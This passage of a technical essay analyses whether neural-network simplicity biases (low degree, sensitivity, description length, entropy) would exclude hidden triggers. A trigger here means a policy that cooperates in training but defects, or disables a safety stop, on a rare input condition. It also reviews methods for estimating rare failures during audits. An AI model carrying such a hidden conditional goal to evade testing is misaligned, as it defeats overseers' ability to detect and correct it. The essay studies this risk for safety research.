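A *random features model* is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay fixed at random values, so only the output weights train. When the output weights start at zero, training finds the smallest ones that fit the data. Abbe and colleagues proved that this model follows the rule in the limit of very many units and input bits, provided the target depends on only a few bits and the activation function meets certain conditions.

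In this model, the penalty on the trigger is enormous even though its Fourier weight is tiny, because high-degree terms need large output weights. Random units treat all bits alike on average, so a unit's weight at degree 20 is, on average, spread evenly over all $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 bits from 1,000. The running example needs a coefficient of $2^{-19}$ on one particular set of 20 bits. If the units' outputs have an average squared size of 1, this requires output weights with a total squared size of at least about $10^{30}$, compared with roughly 1 for the constant policy.

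But that calculation requires the output to be exactly +1 or −1. Many systems compute a score and act on its sign, and the score

$$19 + x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{20}$$

is −1 when all 20 named bits are on and at least +1 otherwise. It has degree 1 and needs a squared size of only about 20,000. The constant policy still has the lower degree, but the gap is far smaller.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on all the 15-bit strings outside the held-out region and averaged the results over ten random starts.

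| Target | Held-out inputs | Lowest-degree fit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | Both bits on | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ |
| $x_1x_2 - 1.25x_2x_3 + 1.5x_3x_1$ | An odd number of the three bits on | $x_3 - 1.25x_1 + 1.5x_2$ |
| Sum of the 15 products of three neighbouring bits, in a circle | First three bits on | Replaces $x_1x_2x_3$ with terms of degree 2 or less |

All three times, the transformer learned a function very close to the lowest-degree fit. For the third target, that fit is wrong by 8 on the held-out eighth of inputs, so its mean squared error over all inputs is $64/8 = 8$, compared with 8.14 for the transformer.

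In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with four-layer transformers. Accuracy on the held-out inputs was 0% for the first target and 4% for the third. They also tested the majority of three bits, holding out inputs with the first two bits on. Accuracy on those inputs was 60%, with large differences between runs. The lowest-degree fit has the right sign on half of those inputs.

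### Networks that depend on a bit that never varied

Some networks follow the rule less closely. Fully connected networks learned a mixture of the lowest-degree fit and the higher-degree target. Higher learning rates increased the target's share, though that share always stayed below half in Abbe and colleagues' learning-rate experiment. A random features model with ReLU units showed no bias toward a product of three bits over a product of four.

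Transformers also departed from the rule when they had a *causal mask*, which lets each position see only itself and earlier positions. Language models that generate text use such masks. Abbe and colleagues trained on the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two always off. Without explicit position information, the share of the higher-degree term was 0.55 for one placement of the bits, 0.47 for another, and at most 0.15 for the other six. With position information, the largest share was 0.17 and the others were at most 0.02.

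These shares are relevant to hidden triggers. If $x_1$ is always off in training, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ are the same function on the training data, so the data cannot determine which one is the target. A share of 0.55 therefore comes from the network's own bias, which made its output depend on a bit that never changed. When that bit turns on, the output goes from $x_2$ to $-0.10x_2$, which has the opposite sign.

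An experiment in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) is even closer to the running example. A transformer was trained to tell whether all 20 bits of a string were on. Half of the training strings had every bit on, and the other half had exactly one bit off, always among the first 15. The last five bits were always on in training, so the lowest-degree fit ignores them. But the transformer was right on every test string in which the off bit was one of those five.

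The proposed explanation is that a transformer can easily search a whole string for an "off" bit, and skipping five positions would complicate the search. The result did not hold for fully connected networks. Abbe and colleagues regard the result as a boundary case because the string contains only the bits in the condition. In their tests with one bit fixed, a transformer could almost recover the product of four bits when the input contained only those four. Adding a few irrelevant bits quickly restored the preference for low-degree functions.

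So a transformer can learn to depend on bits that training never varied. But training rewarded both answers in this experiment, while a hidden conditional goal has to produce harmful behaviour that training never rewarded.

### The cost of dropping untested exceptions

The rule drops useful exceptions along with harmful ones. Suppose the right answer is $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$ is off throughout training. Under the rule, the network learns $x_2$ and is wrong whenever $x_1$ is on. The rule also drops a safety stop that requires 20 warning signs at once if training never includes that combination.

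In the third target above, the transformer replaced the fifteenth product even though the other 14 remain in the lowest-degree fit and together show an obvious pattern. The data therefore hinted at the missing product, unlike cases where nothing suggests the exception and we can hardly expect a network to learn it. After Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for changing the output when the input bits are shuffled, the error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. They suggest that a preference for symmetry or short descriptions may often suit reasoning tasks better than a preference for low degree.

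The lowest-degree behaviour is also not always the safe one. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two sensors is on, because that means they disagree. If the sensor states $x_1$ and $x_2$ are coded as ±1, and the output is −1 for "sound the alarm" and +1 for "stay silent", the right answer is $x_1x_2$. If both sensors are never on together in training, the lowest-degree fit outputs −3 when both are on, so the alarm sounds even though the sensors agree. Choosing the lowest-degree fit has created a trigger here, though it serves no hidden goal.

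The error can grow quickly with the number of named bits. If the right answer is the parity of all 20 named bits and training never includes an input with all of them on, the lowest-degree fit is off by $2^{20}$, about a million, on the held-out inputs.

### Strict and soft preferences

Under the minimum-degree rule, a tiny amount of high-degree weight decides a comparison just as a large amount would. A soft preference makes more complex functions less likely, and a tiny difference in complexity hardly changes the odds.

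For example, suppose that training chooses between functions that fit equally well in proportion to

$$e^{-b\,I[f]},$$

where $I[f]$ is average sensitivity and $b$ is the strength of the bias. The baseline has $I = 0$ and the running example has $I = 20/524{,}288$, so the odds in favour of the baseline are

$$e^{\,20b/524{,}288}.$$

For odds of two to one, $b$ must be $\ln 2 \times 26{,}214$, or about 18,000.

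To see how large that number is, we can ask how a bias this strong would affect ordinary learning. Suppose the correct label is a copy of one input bit. A network that always gives both labels a probability of one half has an average sensitivity of 0, and one that copies the bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Each training example doubles the odds in favour of copying, so copying becomes the more probable of the two only after about $b/\ln 2$ examples.

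| Strength $b$ | Odds for the baseline over the running example | Examples needed to learn to copy one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.004 to 1 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 to 1 | 1,443 |
| 18,170 | 2 to 1 | 26,214 |
| 120,700 | 100 to 1 | about 174,000 |

Real transformers don't seem to have a bias this strong. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned the parity of 4 bits from 30,000 examples. That function has an average sensitivity of 4, so learning it at $b = 18{,}170$ would have taken about 105,000 examples. Learning it from 30,000 requires $b$ below about 5,200, which gives odds of at most 1.22 to 1 against the trigger. Training does not literally follow this formula, so the limit is only a rough guide.

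The odds above are also for a single trigger. For the baseline to outweigh all $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ triggers that use 20 of the 1,000 bits, $b$ would have to be about 2.5 million. This is a small version of the counting argument, and Belrose and Pope's reply also applies here. Real networks need not be equally likely to learn all functions with the same average sensitivity. But if they aren't, some other bias has to rule out the triggers.

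Other preferences could also favour the trigger. At $b = 5{,}200$, the triggered policy becomes as likely as the baseline if it makes the training labels 22% more probable in total, or about 0.00002% per example over a million examples. A policy that copies the baseline exactly in training can't make this improvement, but one with a hidden goal might perform very slightly better in training because of that goal. Some writers claim that a misaligned goal may also be shorter to state. If each extra bit of description halves a policy's odds, saving one bit cancels a two-to-one penalty.

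In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a strong enough preference for certain attention patterns overrode the transformers' preference for low degree. The transformers had an adjustable mask that favoured attention between the positions relevant to the task. At strength 1, accuracy on the held-out inputs was still 0% for $x_1x_2$, 20% for the circular target and 70% for the three-bit majority. At strength 5, it reached about 90% for the circular target and the majority but stayed at 0% for $x_1x_2$. At the strongest setting, 20, it was at least 99% for the majority and the two targets from the table. The preference for low degree was therefore much stronger than a tie-breaker.

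We do not yet know from theory how strong this bias is in large transformers. The proofs of the strict rule cover limiting cases. For inputs that are not bits, *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) derives a bound under which the weight at degree $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{k-p_*}$, where $p_*$ is the lowest degree that fits the training data and $\varepsilon$ is a parameter that goes to zero. At any positive $\varepsilon$, some higher-degree weight can remain.

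Hahn and Rofin cover the full transformer architecture, and part of their argument extends to inputs outside the training set. If small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss, then on long inputs the network must have limited average sensitivity across all inputs, even if no two training strings differ in exactly one bit. But like their main theorem, this result doesn't constrain the running example.

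*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) notes that the evidence for minimum-degree learning came from experiments and much simpler architectures. It proves that transformers generalise well on low-degree functions if an idealised training process favours weights that tolerate small changes. But the guarantee allows some average error, so a policy can satisfy it and still defect on a rare trigger.

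The minimum-degree experiments all used fairly small networks trained from scratch, with inputs of at most 40 bits in Abbe and colleagues' case. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a large pretrained language model. Such a test would be hard to set up because it would need a condition that is absent from the training data. Even if a model has never operated without supervision, its training data probably includes many stories about machines that do.

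## Worst-case sensitivity: a measure that registers rare triggers

The minimum-degree rule can reject a rare trigger because it counts any weight at a high degree, however small. Worst-case sensitivity, the highest sensitivity $s(f,x)$ at any input $x$, also disregards rarity:

$$s(f) = \max_x s(f,x).$$

The running example scores 20, although its average sensitivity is only about 0.00004.

Two related measures also score a policy by its highest value at any input. *Block sensitivity* at an input is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping every bit in any one group changes the output. When all 20 named bits are off, no single flip makes the running example defect, but flipping all 20 together does, so the sensitivity there is 0 and the block sensitivity is 1. *Certificate complexity* at an input is the smallest number of its bits needed to prove what the output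 is. Proving that the running example defects takes all 20 named bits, while any one of them being off is enough to prove that it cooperates.

| Policy on 1,000 bits | Worst-case sensitivity | Block sensitivity | Certificate complexity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running example | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Defects when any of 20 separate groups of 20 bits is all on | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
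| Majority | 501 | 501 | 501 | 1,000 |
| Block-parity trigger | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The fourth policy has 20 triggers instead of one, and its worst-case sensitivity is still 20.

Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010), in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, list how block sensitivity, certificate complexity and degree bound one another. If one of them is small, the others are at most a fixed power of it. Whether worst-case sensitivity belonged with them was an open problem for about thirty years. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled it by proving that

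$$\deg(f) \leq s(f)^2.$$

The policy with 20 separate triggers meets this bound exactly. Combined with an earlier bound on block sensitivity, the theorem also implies that block sensitivity is at most $s(f)^4$.

Huang's short proof builds on a 1992 result by Gotsman and Linial, who showed that the theorem holds if every set of more than half the corners of an $m$-dimensional cube has a member with at least $\sqrt{m}$ neighbours in the set. Huang wrote the cube's edges as a matrix and gave each edge a plus or minus sign so that the matrix squares to $m$ times the identity. Half of its eigenvalues are then $\sqrt{m}$ and half are $-\sqrt{m}$. Deleting the rows and columns of fewer than half the corners leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is still at least $\sqrt{m}$. An eigenvalue of such a matrix can't exceed the largest number of non-zero entries in a row, so some remaining corner has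 at least $\sqrt{m}$ remaining neighbours.

No such bound holds for average sensitivity, because as a trigger requires more bits to have specific values, its degree grows without limit while its average sensitivity approaches zero.

### How rarity forces sensitivity

A trigger of probability $p$ has degree at least $\log_2(1/p)$. For any trigger as rare as the running example's, Huang's theorem therefore gives a worst-case sensitivity of at least $\sqrt{20}$, which rounds up to 5. A direct argument raises this bound to 20.

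Suppose the baseline is constant and every trigger input has a sensitivity of at most $s$. Each trigger input has $n$ neighbours, so at least $d = n - s$ of them are also in the trigger. The trigger must then contain at least $2^d$ strings:

1. Split the strings into two halves by their first bit.
2. If all the trigger's members are in one half, ignore that bit and continue with the others. No member loses a neighbour.
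3. If both halves have members, each member has only one neighbour in the opposite half, so it keeps at least $d - 1$ neighbours in its own. Continue with each half separately.
4. Every time step 3 applies, the number of neighbours still required falls by one and a piece of the trigger splits into two non-empty pieces. When the requirement reaches zero, there are at least $2^d$ pieces with at least one member each.

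The trigger probability is therefore at least $2^{n-s}/2^n = 2^{-s}$, which means that

$$s(f) \geq \log_2(1/p).$$

This is *Simon's lemma*, from the early 1980s. Ambainis and Vihrovs (2014), in *Size of Sets with Small Sensitivity*, explain that only conjunctions of named bits, such as the running example, meet the bound exactly. They also prove that there is a gap above the minimum. For example, if no trigger input has a sensitivity above 20, $p$ is either exactly 1 in 1,048,576 or at least 1.5 times that.

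The edge count behind the earlier bound on average sensitivity gives a slightly stronger result, that trigger inputs have a sensitivity of at least $\log_2(1/p)$ on average. The high worst-case sensitivity therefore does not come from a single unusual string in the trigger.

### Two smooth policies cannot differ only rarely

The bound extends to any baseline with two outputs. Let $f$ and $g$ be policies that disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, and let $h$ report whether they disagree. A flip can change $h$ only if it changes $f$ or $g$, so the sensitivity of $h$ at any input is at most the sum of theirs. Applying Simon's lemma to $h$ gives

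$$s(f) + s(g) \geq \log_2(1/p).$$

If both policies have low worst-case sensitivity, they must disagree often enough for ordinary testing to notice.

| Highest worst-case sensitivity of either policy | Rarest possible disagreement | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 3.1 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

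The frequency argument requires a theorem like this one, which allows no error. The results about average sensitivity allow some error, and a trigger could fall within it.

But the bound limits the sum, and a baseline that already responds to several cues contributes part of it. Suppose the baseline stops its task when ten warning bits are all on, so its worst-case sensitivity is 10. A triggered copy does the same, except that it carries on if ten further bits are also all on. The two policies disagree on 1 input in 1,048,576. The copy's worst-case sensitivity is 11, reached when all ten warning bits and nine of the further bits are on, so disabling the safety stop under this rare condition raises the score by only one.

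### Recovering a policy from a small ball

Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, prove that a function with worst-case sensitivity of at most $s$ is determined by its values on any ball of radius $2s$, meaning all the strings within $2s$ flips of some centre. For example, suppose we know the policy's output on every string with at most $2s$ bits on. A string with $2s + 1$ bits on has $2s + 1$ neighbours with one fewer bit on. At most $s$ of them can differ from it in output, so a majority vote among them gives the string's output. Repeating the vote for strings with $2s + 2$ bits on, then $2s + 3$, and so on, gives the policy's output on every string.

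For 1,000 bits and $s = 2$, the ball contains about 42 billion strings. For $s = 20$, it contains about $6 \times 10^{71}$, a tiny share of all strings but far too many to test.

The method also requires knowing in advance that the policy is smooth. If a tester assumed $s = 5$ and somehow checked every string with at most ten bits on, the running example would cooperate on all of them. The votes would then return "cooperate" for every remaining string, including those in the trigger, and nothing in the tests would reveal that the assumption was wrong.

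An older bound by Simon limits how many bits a smooth policy can depend on. As Gopalan and colleagues state it, a function with worst-case sensitivity $s$ depends on at most $s4^s$ bits. We can check this with the argument about two policies. We choose a bit $i$ that the function $f$ depends on, and compare $f$ with a copy that receives the input with bit $i$ flipped. Where the two disagree, both are sensitive to bit $i$, and flipping it leaves the disagreement in place. Each is sensitive to at most $s-1$ other bits, so at most $2(s-1)$ other flips can end the disagreement, and the two must disagree on at least a share $4^{-(s-1)}$ of inputs. The share on which they disagree is the influence of bit $i$. The influences sum to the average sensitivity, which is at most $s$, so $f$ depends on at most $s4^{s-1}$ bits, a quarter of Simon's bound.

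With $s = 4$, a policy on 1,000 bits depends on at most 256 of them, so a tester could in principle list every cue it uses. With $s = 5$, the limit is 1,280, more bits than the input has.

Gopalan and colleagues also prove a result that would be useful against triggers. If a policy differs from some smooth function on at most a $2^{-cs}$ share of inputs, for a certain constant $c$, an algorithm can recover the smooth function's output at *every* input, including those where the two differ. The algorithm queries the policy at randomly altered strings and combines the answers through repeated majority votes.

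In the running example, one round is enough. Flipping each bit of a trigger input with 10% probability leaves all 20 named bits on in about 12% of the altered copies. The policy cooperates on the other 88%, so the vote restores the baseline's answer. But this method would override a rare safety stop just as easily, and it requires a baseline whose answers hold up under that much noise.

### A logarithmic price

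The bound $\log_2(1/p)$ grows slowly as $p$ shrinks. A one-in-a-billion trigger needs a worst-case sensitivity of only 30, and a one-in-a-trillion trigger needs 40. Majority on 1,000 bits has a worst-case sensitivity of 501, so any limit loose enough to allow majority also allows the running example.

Adding the trigger to a baseline like majority barely changes the worst-case sensitivity. Suppose the baseline cooperates when more than half of the bits are on, and the triggered copy does the same unless the 20 named bits are all on. The worst-case sensitivity is 501 for the baseline and 502 for the triggered copy.

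We can replace average sensitivity with worst-case sensitivity in the earlier soft preference, so that a policy's probability is proportional to $e^{-b\,s(f)}$. The constant baseline then outweighs all $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ triggers that use 20 of the 1,000 bits when $b$ is about 4.8, compared with 2.5 million for average sensitivity. With $b$ at 4.8, a network could still learn to copy one bit from about seven examples and to compute majority from about 3,500. If training had such a bias, it could exclude rare triggers on a constant baseline without preventing ordinary learning. With majority as the baseline, however, $b$ would have to be about 96, and learning majority would take about 69,000 examples.

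There is little sign that training has such a bias. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on the majority function, the networks became as sensitive at near-tied inputs as the function itself. Their sensitivities at individual strings clustered at 0 and at half the string length, the values expected for majority.

### Trained networks have sharp edges

An *adversarial example* is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. In image classifiers, the change can be too faint for a person to see. With language models, attackers search for strings of text that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it normally refuses. Read strictly, the frequency argument's opening premise says that networks avoid sharp changes at every input, and these examples refute that claim.

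The usual remedy is to search for rare triggers and train on the ones found. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others. Training can therefore remove the abrupt changes in behavior that one search found and leave others in place.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to a fixed request. Rewriting the request, with no attempt to attack the model, could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. A rewrite changes many words at once, so this effect is closer to block sensitivity than to sensitivity. It is also weaker evidence of a sharp edge than an adversarial example is, because a model whose probability of a harmful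 answer rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 still nearly always refuses.

Adversarial examples rule out the argument that a network could not contain a trigger because its behaviour would have to change too abruptly. They do not show that training produces hidden conditional goals, because they are mostly scattered errors with no plan behind them.

### Why Lipschitz bounds do not fill the gap

For continuous inputs, the usual worst-case measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number $L$ such that any two outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between their inputs. Gopalan and colleagues describe worst-case sensitivity as a rough analogue of it.

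Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the bound grows with sequence length and the size of the input vectors. All existing upper bounds therefore apply only to inputs from a bounded region, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes. A vocabulary is finite, so its token vectors lie in such a region, and a language model with a fixed maximum sequence length can have a valid bound.

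That bound may be too large to be useful, because bounds for successive layers multiply. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) analyzes a transformer layer by layer. The attention step has a constant of 1 if all its input vectors have unit size, but larger vectors can raise the constant. Each transformer block also adds its output to its input, so the constants of the two parts add. If both constants are 1, the block's bound is 2, and 64 such blocks in a row have a bound of $2^{64}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, unless the designer scales the blocks down.

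Even a small bound on the Lipschitz constant would not single out triggers. On bit strings, with distance counted in flips, this constant is the largest change in output that one flip can cause. For outputs of ±1, it is 2 for every policy that isn't constant, so a bound of 2 or more allows every policy, and a smaller one allows only the two constant policies. Worst-case sensitivity is more informative because it counts how many different flips can change the output at one input.

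With real-valued inputs, a trigger can also be rare without being steep, like the earlier ReLU unit that activates only beyond five standard deviations. The bound $\log_2(1/p)$ depends on the geometry of bit strings, and there is no equivalent bound on the Lipschitz constant for real-valued inputs.

### The cost of finding the trigger

A tester who draws random inputs needs about $1/p$ of them on average to meet the trigger once. For a 95% chance of meeting it, the tester needs about $3/p$, which is 3.1 million inputs in the running example. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester who sees no failure in $n$ samples cannot distinguish between failure probabilities far below $1/n$, such as $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$.

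Measuring sensitivity at random inputs is even less efficient. In the running example, only 21 in 1,048,576 strings have any sensitivity, so a tester would have to examine about 50,000 strings to find one. Each examination takes 1,001 runs, one for the string and one for each flip. That is about 50 million runs in total, compared with about one million if the tester just waits for the policy to defect. A guarantee that worst-case sensitivity is low therefore has to come from a proof or from a search more efficient than random sampling.

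*Importance sampling* is one such search. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event common, then gives each hit a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose each named bit is on 95% of the time instead of half the time. About 36% of strings then set off the trigger, and each counts as 0.0000027 of a hit. A few dozen samples are enough to estimate the trigger's original probability.

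The hard part is finding out which bits to favour. If the policy computes the graded score from earlier, $19 + x_1 + \dots + x_{20}$, and the tester can see it, turning on any named bit lowers the score by 2, so the tester can reach the trigger by flipping one bit at a time and keeping each flip that lowers the score. If the tester sees only the final action, a string with 18 named bits on looks the same as one with none.

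Wu and Hilton found that such searches estimated rare probabilities better overall than methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations. They tested both on transformers with one, two and four layers, estimating how often random text would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, measured with more than four billion samples, were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Their best extrapolation method splits each activation vector into two parts and combines parts from different inputs as though they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

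Searching can fail completely, though. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and found that the searches often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. They also point out that the earlier comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real audit would not have. Their own method splits a rare event into stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes about 20 steps that each succeed half the time. Its estimates were less biased than those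 from Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate. But that bias made the extrapolation method do better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates.

Both methods extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs to behavior on rare ones. If the part of the network that detects the trigger outputs exactly zero on every sampled input, as the ReLU unit with the distant threshold usually would, they have nothing to extrapolate from. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) has a similar limit. It predicts rare failures from the queries in a test set that come closest to causing them. In the running example, every string outside the trigger has exactly zero probability of causing defection, so the test results contain no near misses.

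Wu and Hilton suggest using these estimates to test whether a model behaves well only in training. A tester would construct a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The trigger could be extremely rare in such a distribution, so the method would have to work at probabilities far below those in their experiments.

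Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate from a network's weights how the distribution of activations changes at each layer, without running any inputs through it. For fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks had random weights, and the guarantee is an average over such networks, so it doesn't bound the error for a particular trained network that contains a trigger.

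## Description length: the cost of stating the trigger

Shuffling the input positions leaves average sensitivity, Fourier weight, degree and worst-case sensitivity unchanged, so every measure so far gives the running example the same score whichever 20 bits the policy checks. *Description length*, the number of bits needed to state a function in a fixed language, depends on which bits they are, because a list of 20 scattered positions is longer than the phrase "the first 20".

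The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of its shortest program. No algorithm can calculate it for every function, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file. It also depends on the programming language. One general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator, so changing the language alters any function's complexity by at most the length of a translator. People often ignore this constant. Carlsmith is unsure when that is safe, but it clearly isn't for a single trigger, because the running example's trigger takes about 20 bytes to state and a translator between two real programming languages is far longer.

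### The cost of 20 named bits

Picking out one of the $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 positions from 1,000 takes about 138 bits. (Listing the positions one at a time would take 199 bits, but 61 of those would record an order that makes no difference.) One more bit per position states whether the trigger requires it to be on or off:

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{20} + 20 \approx 138 + 20 = 158 \text{ bits}.$$

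The running example requires all its named bits to be on, so a short phrase could replace the last 20 bits of the description. A typical condition on 20 bits needs all 158 bits. The description must also include the harmful action and the word "unless", which together add some number $c$ of bits.

Suppose training picks among functions that fit the data according to a *prior*, a probability for each function before any data arrive, and that this prior halves with each extra bit of description. The triggered policy is then less probable than its baseline by a factor of $2^{-158}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-48}$, even without counting the overhead. By comparison, the soft preference for low average sensitivity discussed earlier gave odds of at most 1.22 to 1 at realistic strengths.

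But the factor of $2^{-158}$ applies to one particular trigger. There are about $2^{158}$ conditions on 20 bits, so their weights add up to about 1, or $2^{-c}$ with the overhead. If it takes ten bits to state that the policy has some exception of this kind, the odds against the policy having any such trigger are only about 1,000 to 1. Training data barely change these odds, since a million random strings would leave about 39% of these triggers untested.

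A different language can shorten the description of a particular trigger, but not of most triggers. Fewer than $2^{148}$ descriptions are shorter than 148 bits, so in any language at most about one in 1,000 of these triggers can have such a description.

### Short conditions can be extremely rare

| The policy defects when | Trigger probability | Worst-case sensitivity | Bits to state the condition |
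|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scattered bits have given values | $2^{-20}$ | 20 | 158 |
| The first 20 bits are on | $2^{-20}$ | 20 | a few |
| All 1,000 bits match an arbitrary password | $2^{-1000}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All 1,000 bits are on | $2^{-1000}$ | 1,000 | a few |
| The first ten bits have one of 512 arbitrarily chosen settings | 1/2 | at most 10 | about 1,000 |

A policy that defects only when every bit is on does so about $10^{295}$ times less often than the running example, but its condition is much shorter to state. The condition on the first ten bits applies to half of all inputs, and its description is about as long as a 1,000-bit password. We therefore can't infer from a trigger's rarity whether a bias toward short descriptions would exclude it.

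The figure of 158 bits also assumes that the language can refer only to raw input bits. A trained network has internal features that summarise many raw details at once, such as the feature in the earlier example for whether the current date is later than the training data. If a network has a million features, specifying one of them takes about 20 bits. The relevant quantity is then *conditional* description length, the number of extra bits needed given everything the network has already learned. "This is a real deployment" might take a very long condition to express in raw text, but few extra bits if the network already has a feature for it. Learned features usually don't shorten the description of an arbitrary password.

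### Random networks and compressible truth tables

The best evidence that networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions comes from very small networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave random weights to a network with seven on-off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one on-off output. The network has only 128 possible inputs, so its *truth table*, the list of its outputs in a fixed order, is a string of 128 bits. They measured the string's *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which is based on a compression method that detects repeated phrases. All the functions that random weights produced with high probability had low complexity.

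That experiment could not separate the simplicity bias from other properties of the network that might explain why it generalises. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore varied the bias. They used ten-layer tanh networks with 40 units per layer, in which larger random weights weaken the bias towards compressible functions. They drew 100 million random sets of weights and recorded how often each function appeared. At the smallest weight scale, a function's probability fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Lempel-Ziv complexity. At the largest, the bias was much weaker, though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function.

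The team then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any training set of that size, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the other inputs. On simple targets, networks with the stronger bias generalised much better than those with the weaker one. They also tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the less biased networks tended to learn more complex ones.

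This supports the idea that training drops untested exceptions, and it concerns inputs outside the training set. As with the minimum-degree rule, the lost detail can be part of the right answer.

But a prior can be strongly biased against each complex function without being strongly biased against complex functions as a group. The number of strings with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, which cancels a prior of $2^{-K}$. This is why the sum over all 20-bit triggers came out near $2^{-c}$. Mingard and colleagues found the same effect in random networks, which at the smallest weight scale were about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

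The small size of the networks also matters, because with seven inputs the rarest possible trigger has a probability of 1 in 128 and takes seven bits to name. A policy on 1,000 bits has a truth table with $2^{1000}$ entries, which is too many to write out or compress. The preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports similar patterns on two sets of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its complexity measure there is an estimate of the density of decision boundaries, which is closer to sensitivity than to description length.

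### The bias toward nearly constant functions

Random networks also favour functions that give the same output on almost every input. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), an earlier paper by Mingard and colleagues, measures this using the *entropy* of a function's outputs. If a share $q$ of inputs gives the output 1, the entropy is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

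Entropy is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that splits its inputs evenly. On average, an individual low-entropy function is more probable than a high-entropy one, partly because there are so few low-entropy functions. Of the truth tables with 128 entries, only 128 have a single 1, while about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ have equal numbers of 0s and 1s. This bias toward low entropy gets stronger when a one-layer network has an adjustable threshold. In the limit of infinite width, it also grows with the number of ReLU layers.

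A rare trigger on a constant baseline gives very low entropy, about 0.00002 in the running example and less for a rarer trigger. For a truth table with one exception, the two biases roughly agree. Under both, the constant table ranks first and the table with one exception ranks close behind. Its entropy is low, and stating which entry differs takes only seven bits plus the overhead. Either bias could favour the constant table over a table with any particular exception, but a nearly constant table is not complicated by either measure.

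The two measures diverge when the baseline isn't constant. Suppose a policy defects exactly when one particular bit is on. It has the highest possible entropy and a very short description. If we add a trigger that makes it also defect whenever 20 other named bits are all on, the entropy falls by less than a trillionth of a bit, while the description grows by well over 100 bits. A preference for low entropy would therefore very slightly favour adding the trigger, even though a preference for short descriptions would count strongly against it.

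### Small weights and short programs

A recent theorem connects Kolmogorov complexity to something developers actually do. They usually train with *weight decay*, which keeps pushing a network's weights toward zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can therefore run any program. Each weight must be a multiple of some smallest step. If we count a weight of one step as 1, the smallest total weight that computes a function $f$ satisfies

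$$\text{minimum total weight} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as $K(f)$ grows. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position in the network, and stating a position takes about $\log_2 K(f)$ bits.

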